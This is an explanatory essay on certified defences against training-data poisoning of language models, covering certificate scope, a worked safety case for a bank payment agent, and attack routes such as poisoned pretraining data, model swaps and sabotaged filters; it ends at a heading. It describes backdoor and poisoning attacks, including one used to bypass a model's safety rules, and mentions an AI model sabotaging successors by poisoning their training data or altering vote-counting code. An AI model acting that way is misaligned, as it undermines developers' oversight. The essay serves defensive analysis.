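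Both statements can be true, because a developer can deploy a certified model in a bank and still leave it open to other attacks. But someone who read only the abstract would probably expect the certificate to cover the main dangers there. If an assistant transfers money and reads messages from outsiders, an attacker could hide instructions in a message without touching the training data. All 500 copies of the model would receive the same message, so they might all vote for the attacker's transfer, and the certified radius would then be large.

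The impact statement also describes the theorem's scope imperfectly. It excludes triggered backdoors, although a certificate for a prompt that already contains the trigger covers some of them. Ghitu and Wicker leave one of the largest exclusions off the list: poison in the base model's pretraining data.

The paper is more precise in its middle sections. The threat model restricts the attacker to training data, and the text before the experiments on human preferences describes those certificates as "specific to manipulations of preference datasets". The conclusion is broad again, with a claim about "securing entire conversations". That claim depends on counting an attack on a conversation with several turns as a failure unless the attacker maintains the change in every response. This definition makes sense if a user asks "Are you sure?" and the model corrects itself, but less sense for an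 assistant that transfers money, because one wrong transfer is enough to do harm.

### What "0.5% of the dataset" leaves out

According to the abstract, Ghitu and Wicker's certificate for the tool-calling experiment holds when attackers "modify up to 0.5% of the dataset". That dataset is the 50,000 examples used for fine-tuning, and the certificate covers no pretraining text. A reader might take "the dataset" to mean everything the model learned from, which would be a far larger guarantee. The largest model in the pretraining attack by Souly and colleagues learned from 260 billion tokens. Half a per cent of that is 1.3 billion tokens, about 3,000 times as much text as their attack needed.

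The figure is also a median, so at least half of the test requests had a radius of 249 or more, but the abstract gives no information about the rest. A bank would want to know the smallest radii, especially if they belonged to requests involving payments.

"Modify" is also ambiguous. Like Levine and Feizi, Ghitu and Wicker count an edit as two changes, so the certificate's limit of 248 changes allows only 124 edited examples, or about 0.25% of the dataset.

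The percentage mostly depends on how large the team made each part when it divided the data. With ten times as many examples and ten times as many models, the percentage would stay the same, but the attacker would need ten times as many poisoned examples. A defender can therefore better judge the effort an attack would take from the absolute number of poisoned examples.

In the same abstract, Ghitu and Wicker also leave out that their "8-token stability horizons" are an average for an attacker who makes a single change. With nine changes, the average falls to about one token.

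### The parts of a complete claim

The definition of a certificate shows what a complete claim needs. It says that A(D′, x) = A(D, x) for every dataset D′ in T(D), and each part of that statement corresponds to something a reader has to know:

- **The output.** The equals sign means that the answer stays the same. Some certificates promise something else, such as that the model will not produce a listed harmful reply.
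- **The changes.** T states what the attacker can do to the data, such as insert, delete, edit or relabel examples.
- **The budget.** T also limits the number of changes. The number needs a unit and a named dataset, D.
- **The share of inputs.** The proof covers one input, x. A claim about a whole model has to say how many inputs have a proof, and whether the answers to them are correct.
- **What stays fixed.** A includes the training procedure and everything it relies on, such as a base model or a random seed.

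Levine and Feizi's abstract contains almost all of this, and Ghitu and Wicker's contains much less.

| Part | Levine and Feizi's abstract | Ghitu and Wicker's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The classification of an image | The validity of a tool call |
| Changes | Insertions or deletions | Modifications |
| Budget | Nine images on CIFAR-10 | 0.5% of an unnamed dataset |
| Share of inputs | At least half of test images | Not stated |
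| What stays fixed | A hash function assigns the data to separate models | Not stated |

A complete version of Ghitu and Wicker's claim about tool calls could read:

> For at least half of the test requests, an attacker who inserts or deletes up to 248 examples in the 50,000-example fine-tuning set (0.5%) cannot change the vote of 500 fine-tuned models to a different valid tool call. This assumes that the request, base model and training procedure stay the same.

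This takes 48 words, while the original phrase takes 14. It still omits that a third of the calls went to the wrong tool, which would add a few words. It also accepts the reported median as correct, although the printed formula appears to contain a mistake.

Specialists already know that every certificate has a threat model, but they cannot guess the budget, the dataset or the share of inputs. Abstracts are short, but adding 34 words to state these details seems reasonable when the abstract recommends the method for security-critical use.

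### How other people repeat the claims

Papers vary in how carefully they describe earlier certificates. Levine and Feizi explain in a footnote that Steinhardt and colleagues use "certified defense" in a different sense, for a guarantee about overall accuracy that depends on an assumption about the data. Rose and Oprea describe the same work in one line as "upper bounds on the total test error", leaving out the word "approximate" and both assumptions. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which covers poisoning and two related problems, describes certified methods in general as aiming for guarantees against "a wider range of poisoning attacks". This is accurate when the comparison is with defences against one known attack, but it gives no information about the budget.

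A guide to attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also omits the budget. Under backdoor poisoning, it lists Levine and Feizi's method as a certified defence that reduces "the impact of poisoned samples", without mentioning the size of the certificate or the possibility that the trigger itself might fool a clean model. The guide is more precise about attacks on finished models, where it names the distance measure that randomized smoothing uses and explains that only some test inputs receive a certificate. A similar sentence about the poisoning certificates would have been appropriate.

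NIST also says that Steinhardt and colleagues proposed outlier detection for finding poisoned examples. This description omits both their certificate and their warning that attackers can get around outlier detection when the detector learns from poisoned data. A reader might adopt the defence without learning about its main weakness.

An open textbook from eCampusOntario overstates the protection that Levine and Feizi's work offers, even though it doesn't mention a proof. It describes the work as a way of dividing data so that an attacker needs more poison to compromise "all smaller classifiers", but the attacker only has to change enough votes to overturn the winning class's lead.

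The most serious change appears in *NLG Poisoning Certification Gap*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's database of language model weaknesses. The entry draws on Ghitu and Wicker's paper and gives the example of an attacker who changes the amount of a transfer by poisoning a financial assistant with 250 fine-tuning examples. Ghitu and Wicker used a financial assistant only to illustrate how a certificate might look on a screen, and they never carried out this attack. Their number is a lower bound on what an attacker would need against a vote of many models.

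Promptfoo presents that lower bound as the size of a successful attack and applies it to an ordinary model instead of the vote. An ordinary model has no such certificate, so an attacker might need far fewer than 250 examples. A security team that relied on the entry could set its alarm threshold much too high.

The entry also recommends Ghitu and Wicker's method as a remedy without listing the attacks that their impact statement excludes. It suggests retraining only the last layers to save time and says this may "slightly reduce accuracy", but in the experiment it reduced accuracy by 13 percentage points and the median radius by about a third. The company links to the paper and notes that nobody has independently verified the findings, but it does not say that the findings never included the attack with 250 examples.

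Another exaggeration in the entry comes from the original paper. Promptfoo reports that a different attack, which Ghitu and Wicker did carry out, succeeded 40–48% of the time on standard models. It copied this range correctly from the paper's introduction, which describes only the most successful attacks. The full results contain 24 success rates for single models. Only three are 40% or higher, the median is about 20%, and the lowest is 1.3%.

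Papers that discuss earlier certificates can also preserve those certificates' limits. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, an article by the software company ServiceNow, explains that much research on certificates assumes a static attacker, who changes part of a stored dataset before training begins. ServiceNow had a reason to be precise, because its article is about attackers who keep adapting while a model learns. Levine and Feizi had a similar reason to be precise about a competing certificate by Weber and colleagues. They report that its largest radius on a simple digit-recognition task was two pixels across all 13,007 training images. Researchers who want to improve on a certificate have to identify what it fails to cover, so their papers can be a better source for its limits than the original abstract.

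## What a certificate can support in a safety argument

A certificate settles only part of the question of whether a model is safe enough to use. Engineers in several industries answer this kind of question with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil companies and railways followed after their own disasters. Under this system, the regulator sets the goals and each company has to argue that its design meets them.

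A poisoning certificate can support one claim in a safety case. How much it adds depends on how likely the other claims are to be false, and those claims need different kinds of evidence.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and developed templates for AI safety cases. The templates are built from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot pay an account that the customer has not approved". Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result, a log or a proof. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims usually rest on several smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

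It is easy to leave out the argument that connects evidence to a safety claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. The equivalent mistake with a certificate would be to write that the agent is safe from poisoning because the median radius was 249. That conclusion needs reasons to believe that real attackers are unlikely to make more than 249 changes and would not attack in some other way.

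A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One step in the argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two counterexamples to this step, neither of which required stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

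These examples count against the claim itself, but a defeater can also undermine the evidence for it. Suppose a developer relies on an access log to show that nobody altered the training data, and a reviewer finds that employees can edit the log. The data may still be intact, but the log is no longer a reason to think so.

### What a proof needs before it counts as evidence

Lee and colleagues include formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, among the seven kinds of evidence in their templates. They judge it mainly on whether the proof is sound, the tools are qualified, and the verified model matches the system in use. They also want developers to state the assumptions clearly and to cover the properties that matter most.

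For partition aggregation, soundness is the easy part, because a reviewer can check the proof in minutes. To qualify the tool, which means showing that the software can be trusted with its task, two programmers could write it separately and compare their results on the same recorded votes. This would take little effort because the software only has to count votes, and it would be worth doing because the formula printed in Ghitu and Wicker's paper on language models appears to give too large a radius when the vote is split.

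It is harder to show that the certified system matches the deployed one. The proof covers a vote among models that the developer trained separately and repeatably. A deployed agent also has standing instructions, access to tools, and software that turns the winning answer into a bank transaction. If an engineer later replaces the vote with a single model to get faster responses, the certificate no longer applies.

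The proof may also cover the wrong property. In the tool-calling experiment, the models voted on which tool to call, but a thief could leave that choice unchanged and still make the agent transfer money to the wrong account. A useful certificate for payments would have to cover the complete call, including the payee and the amount. The developer could have the models vote on complete calls, treating each distinct call as a separate answer. The same proof would apply, but models that agree on the tool may disagree about the details, which would reduce the radius.

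### An argument for a payment agent

Suppose a bank builds an agent to make payments for customers and, as Ghitu and Wicker imagine, has it show a certificate with each answer. The bank fine-tunes 500 copies of an open model, each on a separate part of a 50,000-example dataset, and the copies vote on each complete call. The agent acts alone only if the certified radius is at least 100. Otherwise, it passes the request to an employee.

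If 340 copies vote to pay an electricity company £80, and the most popular alternative gets 120 votes, the radius is at least 109 and the agent makes the payment. If the vote is 300 to 180, the radius is at most 60 and an employee decides.

The top claim of the safety case is this:

> During its first year, the agent will not, acting alone, make a harmful tool call because of poisoned training data.

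"Because of" means that clean data would have led to a different call. If the agent misreads £50 as £500 without any interference, that error violates a different safety claim. So does a payment caused by instructions that a criminal hid in an email. The bank needs separate arguments for those risks.

The certificate supports only the first of the five sub-claims in the table.

| Sub-claim | A possible defeater |
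|---|---|
| No set of up to 100 insertions or deletions in the fine-tuning data could change a call that the agent makes alone | A preprocessing step uses all the data, so one example can affect every copy |
| Attackers made no more than 100 such changes | One outside supplier provided 4,000 examples |
| The base model has no relevant backdoor | Its pretraining data came from web pages that anybody could publish |
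| The training run and the deployed system match the proof | A software update replaced the vote with a single copy |
| Nobody with inside access changed the weights or the code | An administrator can switch off the log |

If all five sub-claims are true, the top claim follows, because the clean dataset is within 100 changes of the bank's and would have led to the same call. The last sub-claim is necessary because an insider could replace the certified models with a poisoned one trained elsewhere.

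The bank's agent passes doubtful requests to a person. This resembles what Lee and colleagues call an envelope-constrained claim, in which a system is safe within tested limits and hands over to a person when it detects that it has left them. The agent can detect a close vote, but it can't detect that it has left its limits when an attacker has made 5,000 changes and won almost every vote. Evidence that the attacker stayed within the budget therefore has to come from outside the model.

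### Adding up the ways to fail

The top claim can be false only if at least one sub-claim is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities of the separate failures, whether or not the failures are related. The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works:

- an error in the proof or its software: 0.001
- more than 100 changes to the fine-tuning data: 0.02
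- an attack by an excluded route, which here means a poisoned base model, a mismatch with the proof or an insider: 0.05

The probability of a harmful call caused by poisoning is then at most

0.001 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.071.

The sum is a slight overestimate of the chance that something fails. If the three failures were independent, that chance would be 0.0699. If the smaller failures happened only when an excluded route was also open, it would be 0.05. The chance of harm is lower still, because an attacker who exceeds the budget may not succeed.

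The next table shows how much the bank could gain by improving each part of the argument.

| Improvement | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.071 |
| Rule out errors in the proof and software | 0.070 |
| Halve the chance of an exceeded budget | 0.061 |
| Rule out an exceeded budget | 0.051 |
| Halve the chance of an attack by an excluded route | 0.046 |

A certification method with a larger radius would reduce only the chance that an attack exceeds the budget. Even a method that tolerated unlimited changes to the fine-tuning data would leave the limit at 0.051. Halving the chance of an attack by a route the threat model excludes would lower the limit more.

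The certificate can still be useful. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody poisoned at least one fine-tuning example. Without a certificate, the bank cannot rule out that one example is enough, so the upper limit is 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. The certificate reduces this to 0.071, about a fifth as much. But if careful data collection had already reduced the chance of any poison to 3%, the limit without a certificate would be 0.08, and running 500 models for the certificate would lower it by only 0.009.

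So the certificate is most valuable when a little poison is likely but a lot is not. A bank might be in this position if it collected a few examples from each of many customers. It would gain much less if all the examples came from one supplier, who could poison either none of them or thousands.

A real bank would struggle to estimate these probabilities. Nobody has a record of how often attackers poison fine-tuning data, so the 0.02 would be a judgement, and the total would be no more reliable than the judgements behind it. The sum also leaves out any route the bank didn't think of. If it missed one with a probability of 0.04, the correct limit would be 0.111.

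The bank can guard against unknown routes with a check that works whatever the cause of the bad call. If customers had to confirm every new payee, and this stopped nine out of ten harmful payments, the limit for completed payments would fall from 0.071 to 0.0071. This assumes the check works equally well against every route, which it would not if an insider could switch it off. NIST's guide likewise advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and design applications that limit the damage from outputs an attacker controls.

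### The routes a developer has to cover

The most useful list of routes comes from *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The report covers the most advanced general-purpose models, but most of the routes also apply to the bank's agent. The table matches each route with evidence recommended in the report.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Suitable evidence | Does the bank's certificate cover it? |
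|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | Usually none, since the data is public | Records of sources and dates, data filtering, audits of the model | No |
| Poisoned post-training data, including fine-tuning data | Usually inside access | Tamper-resistant storage, approval by several people, a log of every change | Yes, up to 100 changes |
| A swapped model | Inside access | Signed checkpoints, regular checks of the running model | No |
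| Edited weights | Inside access | Comparison with saved checkpoints | No |
| A sabotaged data filter | Inside access | Planted samples that the filter should catch, approval for changes to the filter | Only if the extra poison stays within the budget |

Poisoning the pretraining data is the easiest route for an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, learned from that text, and users could then get around its safety rules. Such attackers cannot be sure that their text will survive filtering or have the effect they want.

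The bank has little control over this route because it did not train the base model. A digital signature can prove that the model came from the supplier, but not that the supplier's data was clean. Detailed records of the pretraining data would be better evidence, but few suppliers of large models publish them. The bank could test the model for suspicious behaviour, although Banerjee and Aarne consider such tests unlikely to uncover a backdoor if the tester cannot examine the model's weights. The bank can examine them if the model is open.

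Filtering is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to publish 250,000. According to Banerjee and Aarne, those documents would make up only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens a very large model might train on. Some poison is also hard to recognise. In the Phantom Transfer attack, a language model judge could not pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

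Unlike the other evidence, the certificate covers even perfectly disguised poison. It relies on counting votes, which works regardless of what the poisoned examples look like, so up to 100 of them in the fine-tuning data could not change a certified call. The bank can also combine the certificate with a filter. If the filter catches 99% of poisoned examples, an attacker has to submit around 10,000 to get 100 through.

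This combination works only if the filter evaluates each example separately. If the filter compares examples with each other, one poisoned example might cause it to discard many clean ones. One submission would then cause many changes to the training set, and the bank could no longer rely on its count.

Not all post-training data is private. Some developers train models on users' ratings, so an attacker could provoke bad answers and then give them a thumbs-up. Other data is downloaded from lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace its contents. NIST describes a simple remedy for this: the dataset's publisher also publishes a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the item. The hashes are good evidence that nobody replaced the data after publication, but not that it was clean beforehand.

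A model swap involves no poisoned data on the developer's side, so a data certificate cannot address it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that the leading AI companies probably do not yet reliably prevent swaps, and that a swap could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. The main defence is to compare the hash of the running model with that of the approved one.

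The training run itself is harder to verify because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers could make training runs repeatable so that an auditor could check them, but they say this needs more research for large models. The bank has an easier task because its training is already repeatable and fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. An auditor could therefore repeat the whole run on the same type of machine and check that the finished models have the same hashes. Matching hashes would be strong evidence that the deployed models came from the recorded data and code, but would not show whether the base model was poisoned.

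The IAPS list's treatment of criminals may not suit a payment agent. Banerjee and Aarne do not consider criminals a major threat, because they expect ransomware and data theft to pay better than tampering with a model. That seems less likely for a model that can transfer money, so the bank should probably put criminals near the top of its own list.

### Whether the certificate sharpens the argument or distracts from it

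The case for including a certificate is that it replaces a question nobody can answer with one a company can investigate. The bank only has to argue that attackers made no more than 100 changes, rather than that no possible set of poisoned examples could trigger a harmful payment. Auditors know how to investigate the narrower claim by examining suppliers, employees and records.

Suppose 2,500 employees each write 20 of the 50,000 examples, and the system prevents them from changing anyone else's. Replacing an example counts as two changes, so one dishonest employee can make up to 40. Two can make up to 80, which is within the budget, but three can make 120, which exceeds it. The sub-claim about the budget therefore holds as long as no more than two employees are dishonest. A manager can understand that condition and might well doubt it, since three dishonest people out of 2,500 is not a remote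 possibility. The bank could respond by raising the required radius or reducing the number of examples each person writes.

The opposing argument is that a certificate draws attention to the part of the case that is already strongest. A certificate comes with a theorem, a formula and an exact number, so it could easily fill ten pages while the claim that the base model is clean gets one sentence. The invented probabilities illustrate this danger, with errors in the proof and software contributing 0.001 to the total and the excluded routes contributing 0.05.

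Recent criticism of AI safety cases suggests this worry is realistic. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case praised its clear structure and thoughtful evaluations, but they could not find a description of the system it covered. They could not tell whether "the AI model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards, or whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. The case also did not define severe harm. The reviewers spent about four months of working time on the review, and most of the gaps they found were outside DeepMind's evaluations.

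Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. This has happened in other industries. Habli and colleagues note that the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted the problem. They also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation.

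Certificates make it easy to produce a safety argument that looks stronger than it is. A developer can train the models, find that most answers have a radius of at least 100, and then claim that attackers will make no more than 100 changes. The sub-claim about the budget would look reasonable, but the number would have come from the certificate rather than from any knowledge of the attackers. To avoid this, the developer should set the budget before calculating any radii, using what it knows about who supplied the data. If the certified radii are smaller than that budget, the developer should record in the safety case that the certificate failed.

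Another objection from Feakins and colleagues partly supports certificates. They complain that AI developers tend to build a system first and then look for reasons to call it safe. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that tests are only one part of the safety argument. Partition aggregation fits this ideal fairly well, because the developer has to divide the data before training and accept less accurate models in return, and can't add the method to a finished model.

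Feakins and colleagues also doubt that formal methods can handle the complexity of general-purpose neural networks. This is a serious problem for methods that calculate every set of parameters that training could reach. It matters less for voting, where the proof is the same for models of any size, so the main obstacle is cost.

With the invented figures, both sides are partly right. The certificate is worth having if small-scale poisoning is likely, but once the bank has it, further work on it would be a poor use of time. A reviewer can test for distraction by checking whether the sub-claims most likely to fail also have the most evidence. The external reviewers recommend listing every defeater in the whole argument, which would serve the same purpose.

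A safety case also needs a limit on how long it remains valid. If the bank retrains the copies next month with new examples, it has to recount the votes, and its evidence about who supplied the data is out of date. Lee and colleagues want every safety case to list the events that require a new review. They found that at most about 10% of the studies they examined linked safety claims to monitoring after release.

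### What developers have published

No developer appears to have relied on a poisoning certificate in a published safety case or system card. Safety cases are still new in AI, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun to explore documents inspired by them. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on tests of the model's abilities, and it addressed the risk of the model deceiving its developers, not of an attacker poisoning the data.

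Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discusses poisoning in its risk reports, but usually with the model as the attacker. METR (2026), a research organisation that reviewed the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, lists eight ways in which sabotage by an AI system could lead to a later catastrophe, including by poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the later model Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on monitoring the training data and on testing that monitoring with simulated attacks.

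A certificate that covers up to 100 poisoned examples would not help much against a model trying to influence its successor. Developers use AI systems to write and filter training data, so such a model might have access to millions of examples. It might also be able to change the code that counts the votes.

Certificates that covered enough poisoned documents could still be valuable for behaviour that is hard to detect, because their guarantees don't depend on detection. Anthropic has said it expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch" (quoted in NDTV, 2026). But covering even 250 poisoned pretraining documents would take hundreds of separately pretrained models, which no developer of large models is likely to pay for.

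A data filter may be a more practical place to start. Banerjee and Aarne warn that attackers could poison the examples from which a filter learns, so that it later lets other poison through. Some filters are small classifiers that only decide whether to keep or discard an example, so a developer could feasibly train hundreds of them and take a vote. The certificate would then support the claim that the filter works as intended, which makes it more believable that only a small number of poisoned examples reach the main model.

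### The EU AI Act and NIST

The EU AI Act will require some developers to address poisoning, but it does not require proofs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data, where appropriate. The same sentence covers attacks on pretrained components. The bank's certificate limits the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data, so it would be relevant to part of the requirement, but the bank would still need other measures for the base model. Article 15 would apply to the agent only if the agent counted as high-risk under the Act.

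These obligations do not take effect until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

The law doesn't specify how to measure robustness. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and certified accuracy at a stated budget could be one of them. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope their analysis will inform the technical standards. If a standard adopted certified accuracy, it would have to specify who sets the budget, because otherwise a developer could pick a budget that gave an impressive percentage.

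In its 2025 guide, NIST calls the results on certified defences encouraging but says more research is needed to extend them to more complex models and improve their performance. It describes very large models, including language models, as a further challenge. It also suggests combining data cleaning with cryptographic records of the data's origin, which would help the bank justify its assumed budget.

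The guide gives one reason developers may be slow to adopt certificates. In fields such as avionics and cryptography, formal methods are so expensive that people use them mainly where regulations require them, and Article 15 does not require them.

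## Proposals for stating what a certificate leaves out

Anyone writing a safety argument needs to know which attacks a certificate leaves out, but papers scatter that information across abstracts, footnotes and impact statements. A scope statement would collect it in one list of what the certificate covers, assumes and leaves out. Researchers working on attacks against machine learning, drone safety, robotics and data privacy have proposed several formats that could serve as models.

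### Formats from research on attacks and certificates

The simplest format is a numbered list of assumptions beside the theorem. In their paper on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues list two assumptions, one about the random seed and one about the attacker's influence, just before they define the problem their method solves. In a footnote, they add that four earlier papers make the same assumptions, which helps readers compare the certificates.

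The list is short enough to read, but it omits the conditions on training order and on the bounds for substituted examples, which Sosnin and colleagues state in the preceding subsection. Anyone who copied only the numbered list into a safety case would leave out both conditions. The format also has no place for attacks that the researchers considered and left out, so readers have to work out that an attacker who can act only through the training data cannot edit the finished model's weights.

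Rose and Oprea change how they report the result itself. They write their four limits on the attacker as a list:

ρ = (number of poisoned examples, change to each example's features, change to its label, change to the test input).

The robustness region of an input is the set of all combinations ρ under which no permitted attack changes the answer.

The simplest version of their calculation gives an idea of how much one limit affects another. Suppose a defender trains each model on 100 images drawn at random from 60,000, with random noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 added to every pixel, and the leading answer is ahead by 50 percentage points. If a sample contains s poisoned images, each moved by a distance of at most ε, the whole sample has moved by at most ε√s. The noise masks part of this movement, so the poison can shift the probability of any answer by at most

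2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The defender averages this over the number of poisoned images that a random sample is likely to contain. The answer is safe as long as the average shift is below 25 points, which is half the lead. If the attacker can also move the test image by a distance of δ, then √(ε²s + δ²) replaces ε√s.

| Largest change to each poisoned image | Largest change to the test image | Poisoned images tolerated (approximate) |
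|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 500 |
| 1 | None | 255 |
| 2 | None | 180 |
| No limit | None | 170 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 65 |

A paper that reported only a radius of 255 would omit that the radius falls by a third if the attacker can redraw the images completely. It falls by three-quarters if the attacker can also change the test image by 0.25, about as much as brightening one black pixel to a quarter of full brightness.

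The region has four dimensions, so Rose and Oprea plot slices of it, such as certified accuracy against the share of poisoned images for a few limits on each image. It has no axis for inserted or deleted examples because their attacker cannot insert or delete any. The format therefore shows how quickly the guarantee shrinks inside the threat model, but nothing about attacks outside it.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) developed the FAIL model in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* because researchers were describing attackers inconsistently. The model covers attacks on both training data and finished models. Its letters stand for the features and learning algorithm the attacker knows, the training instances they have, and their leverage, meaning the features they can change.

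For each letter, a reviewer records whether a paper specifies a limit on the attacker, omits it, or doesn't need one because the dimension is irrelevant. Suciu and colleagues apply this to Carlini and colleagues' attack on already trained models. Carlini's paper specifies that the attacker knows the algorithm but omits whether the attacker knows the features. Training instances are irrelevant because the attack does not use them. For defences, the reviewer records whether each dimension is a source of secrecy or a way to make attacks harder.

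The distinction between "omitted" and "irrelevant" would be useful in any scope statement, because a blank entry could mean either. FAIL's four dimensions fit certificates less well. Ghitu and Wicker assume an attacker who knows the dataset, the architecture, the training order and the settings, and who can give a poisoned example any content. A FAIL review would show that their certificate does not depend on secrecy. But Suciu and colleagues treat the number of poisoned examples as a separate constraint on the attacker, not as one of the four dimensions, so certificates against nine changes and 900 changes could get identical FAIL reviews.

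### Formats adapted from other fields

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) comes from the engineering of safety-critical systems such as drones. It reviews 46 papers and presents a form for recording one defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim. The form has about two dozen fields, grouped under what, why, who, when, where and how. The fields include the claim at stake, the rationale for doubting it, the assumptions behind that rationale, the severity of the problem and the risk that remains after any fix.

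One sample card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumed that using several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card's rationale, badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors, so the combination may be less reliable than engineers expected.

A card for Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling certificate could list a possible backdoor in the base model and rate its severity as high. The rationale would be that all 500 copies share this model. The field for triggering events could list any change to the base model as a reason for the developer to review the card.

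The form works well for explaining a single exclusion, but it has no field for what the certificate covers. A certificate with eleven scope conditions would also need more than 250 entries. Even completed entries can be unclear. For example, the drone card describes delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violating a two-second requirement, without explaining how.

Another proposal concerns defences that developers reuse in new kinds of systems, such as world models, which predict what will happen if an agent (a robot, for example) takes a particular action. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that existing poisoning defences, including certified ones, were not designed for a complete system that acts on such predictions. They ask people who reuse these defences to state explicitly what the defences assume about labels and the form of the trigger, as well as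 the assumption that training examples are drawn independently from one distribution.

The request matters because the same budget can mean something different in the new setting. A robot's training examples often form a chain, in which each example starts in the state where the previous one ended. An attacker who falsifies one state may therefore have to edit two examples. If each edit counts as a deletion and an insertion, one false state uses four changes, and a certificate for 248 changes covers only 62 false states. If the false state also changes the robot's behavior, many later examples may change too.

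Wang, Zhang and colleagues do not offer a form, and their three kinds of assumption leave out the budget. Some of the assumptions they list would also be irrelevant to partition aggregation, because its proof assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like and holds even if the training examples depend on each other.

### The precedent of differential privacy

Cullen and colleagues also want researchers to present certificates as assurances tied to a specific threat model, size of change and data distribution, and to put each radius in context. A radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know whether all the other images in the dataset also lie within that distance. For poisoning, it would help to compare the radius with the number of examples that the largest contributor supplied.

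The advice to share certificates only with trusted users seems to conflict with being open about what a certificate leaves out, but a developer could publish the scope statement and keep the radii of individual answers private.

Cullen and colleagues take differential privacy as their precedent. Its main setting is a number called ε. In the basic version, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 148 when ε = 5, so two organisations can both truthfully promise differential privacy and offer very different protection. Cullen and colleagues repeat a warning from that field that organisations may say little about such choices and use the guarantee as advertising.

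Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry". According to *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), the registry was meant to help organisations learn from each other, make oversight possible and press organisations to provide meaningful privacy. It would record more than ε, because other choices also affect the guarantee.

Progress on registries of differential privacy deployments has been slow. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, describe a blog post that has listed deployments since 2021 and a more systematic registry started by the company Oblivious in 2024. A prototype went public in September 2025 with a proposal that NIST host it. Nanayakkara and colleagues filled their own version with 21 deployments, but another survey had found at least 42 in papers and blog posts.

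Nanayakkara and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure, so that organisations can start with little effort. The lowest tier requires only basic information such as the name and purpose of the data product. The second adds ε and the privacy unit, meaning what the guarantee protects, such as a person or a single event. Only the third requires the trust assumptions, and it is also where they recommend listing quantities that the method leaves unprotected. A registry of poisoning certificates built this way could contain many entries that list no exclusions. It would be better to require the exclusions in the lowest tier and make the technical detail optional.

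No published evidence seems to show that registries have improved practice. Nobody appears to have compared the settings organisations chose, or the details they disclosed, before and after a registry existed. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, report that organisations often still do not fully disclose the guarantees of their deployments. Even the registries do not always label the privacy unit clearly. The paper's judgement came shortly before the newest prototype launched publicly, so it is too early to call the idea a failure.

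A registry also cannot show which setting is right. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) argues that nobody can prove a choice of ε wrong in general, because people disagree about what counts as a privacy violation. Poisoning budgets are easier to test. If a developer assumes attackers control at most 100 examples and an investigation finds one who supplied 300, the assumption was wrong. A public record of assumed budgets could become more useful as investigators uncover real attacks.

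### A scope statement for a tool-calling certificate

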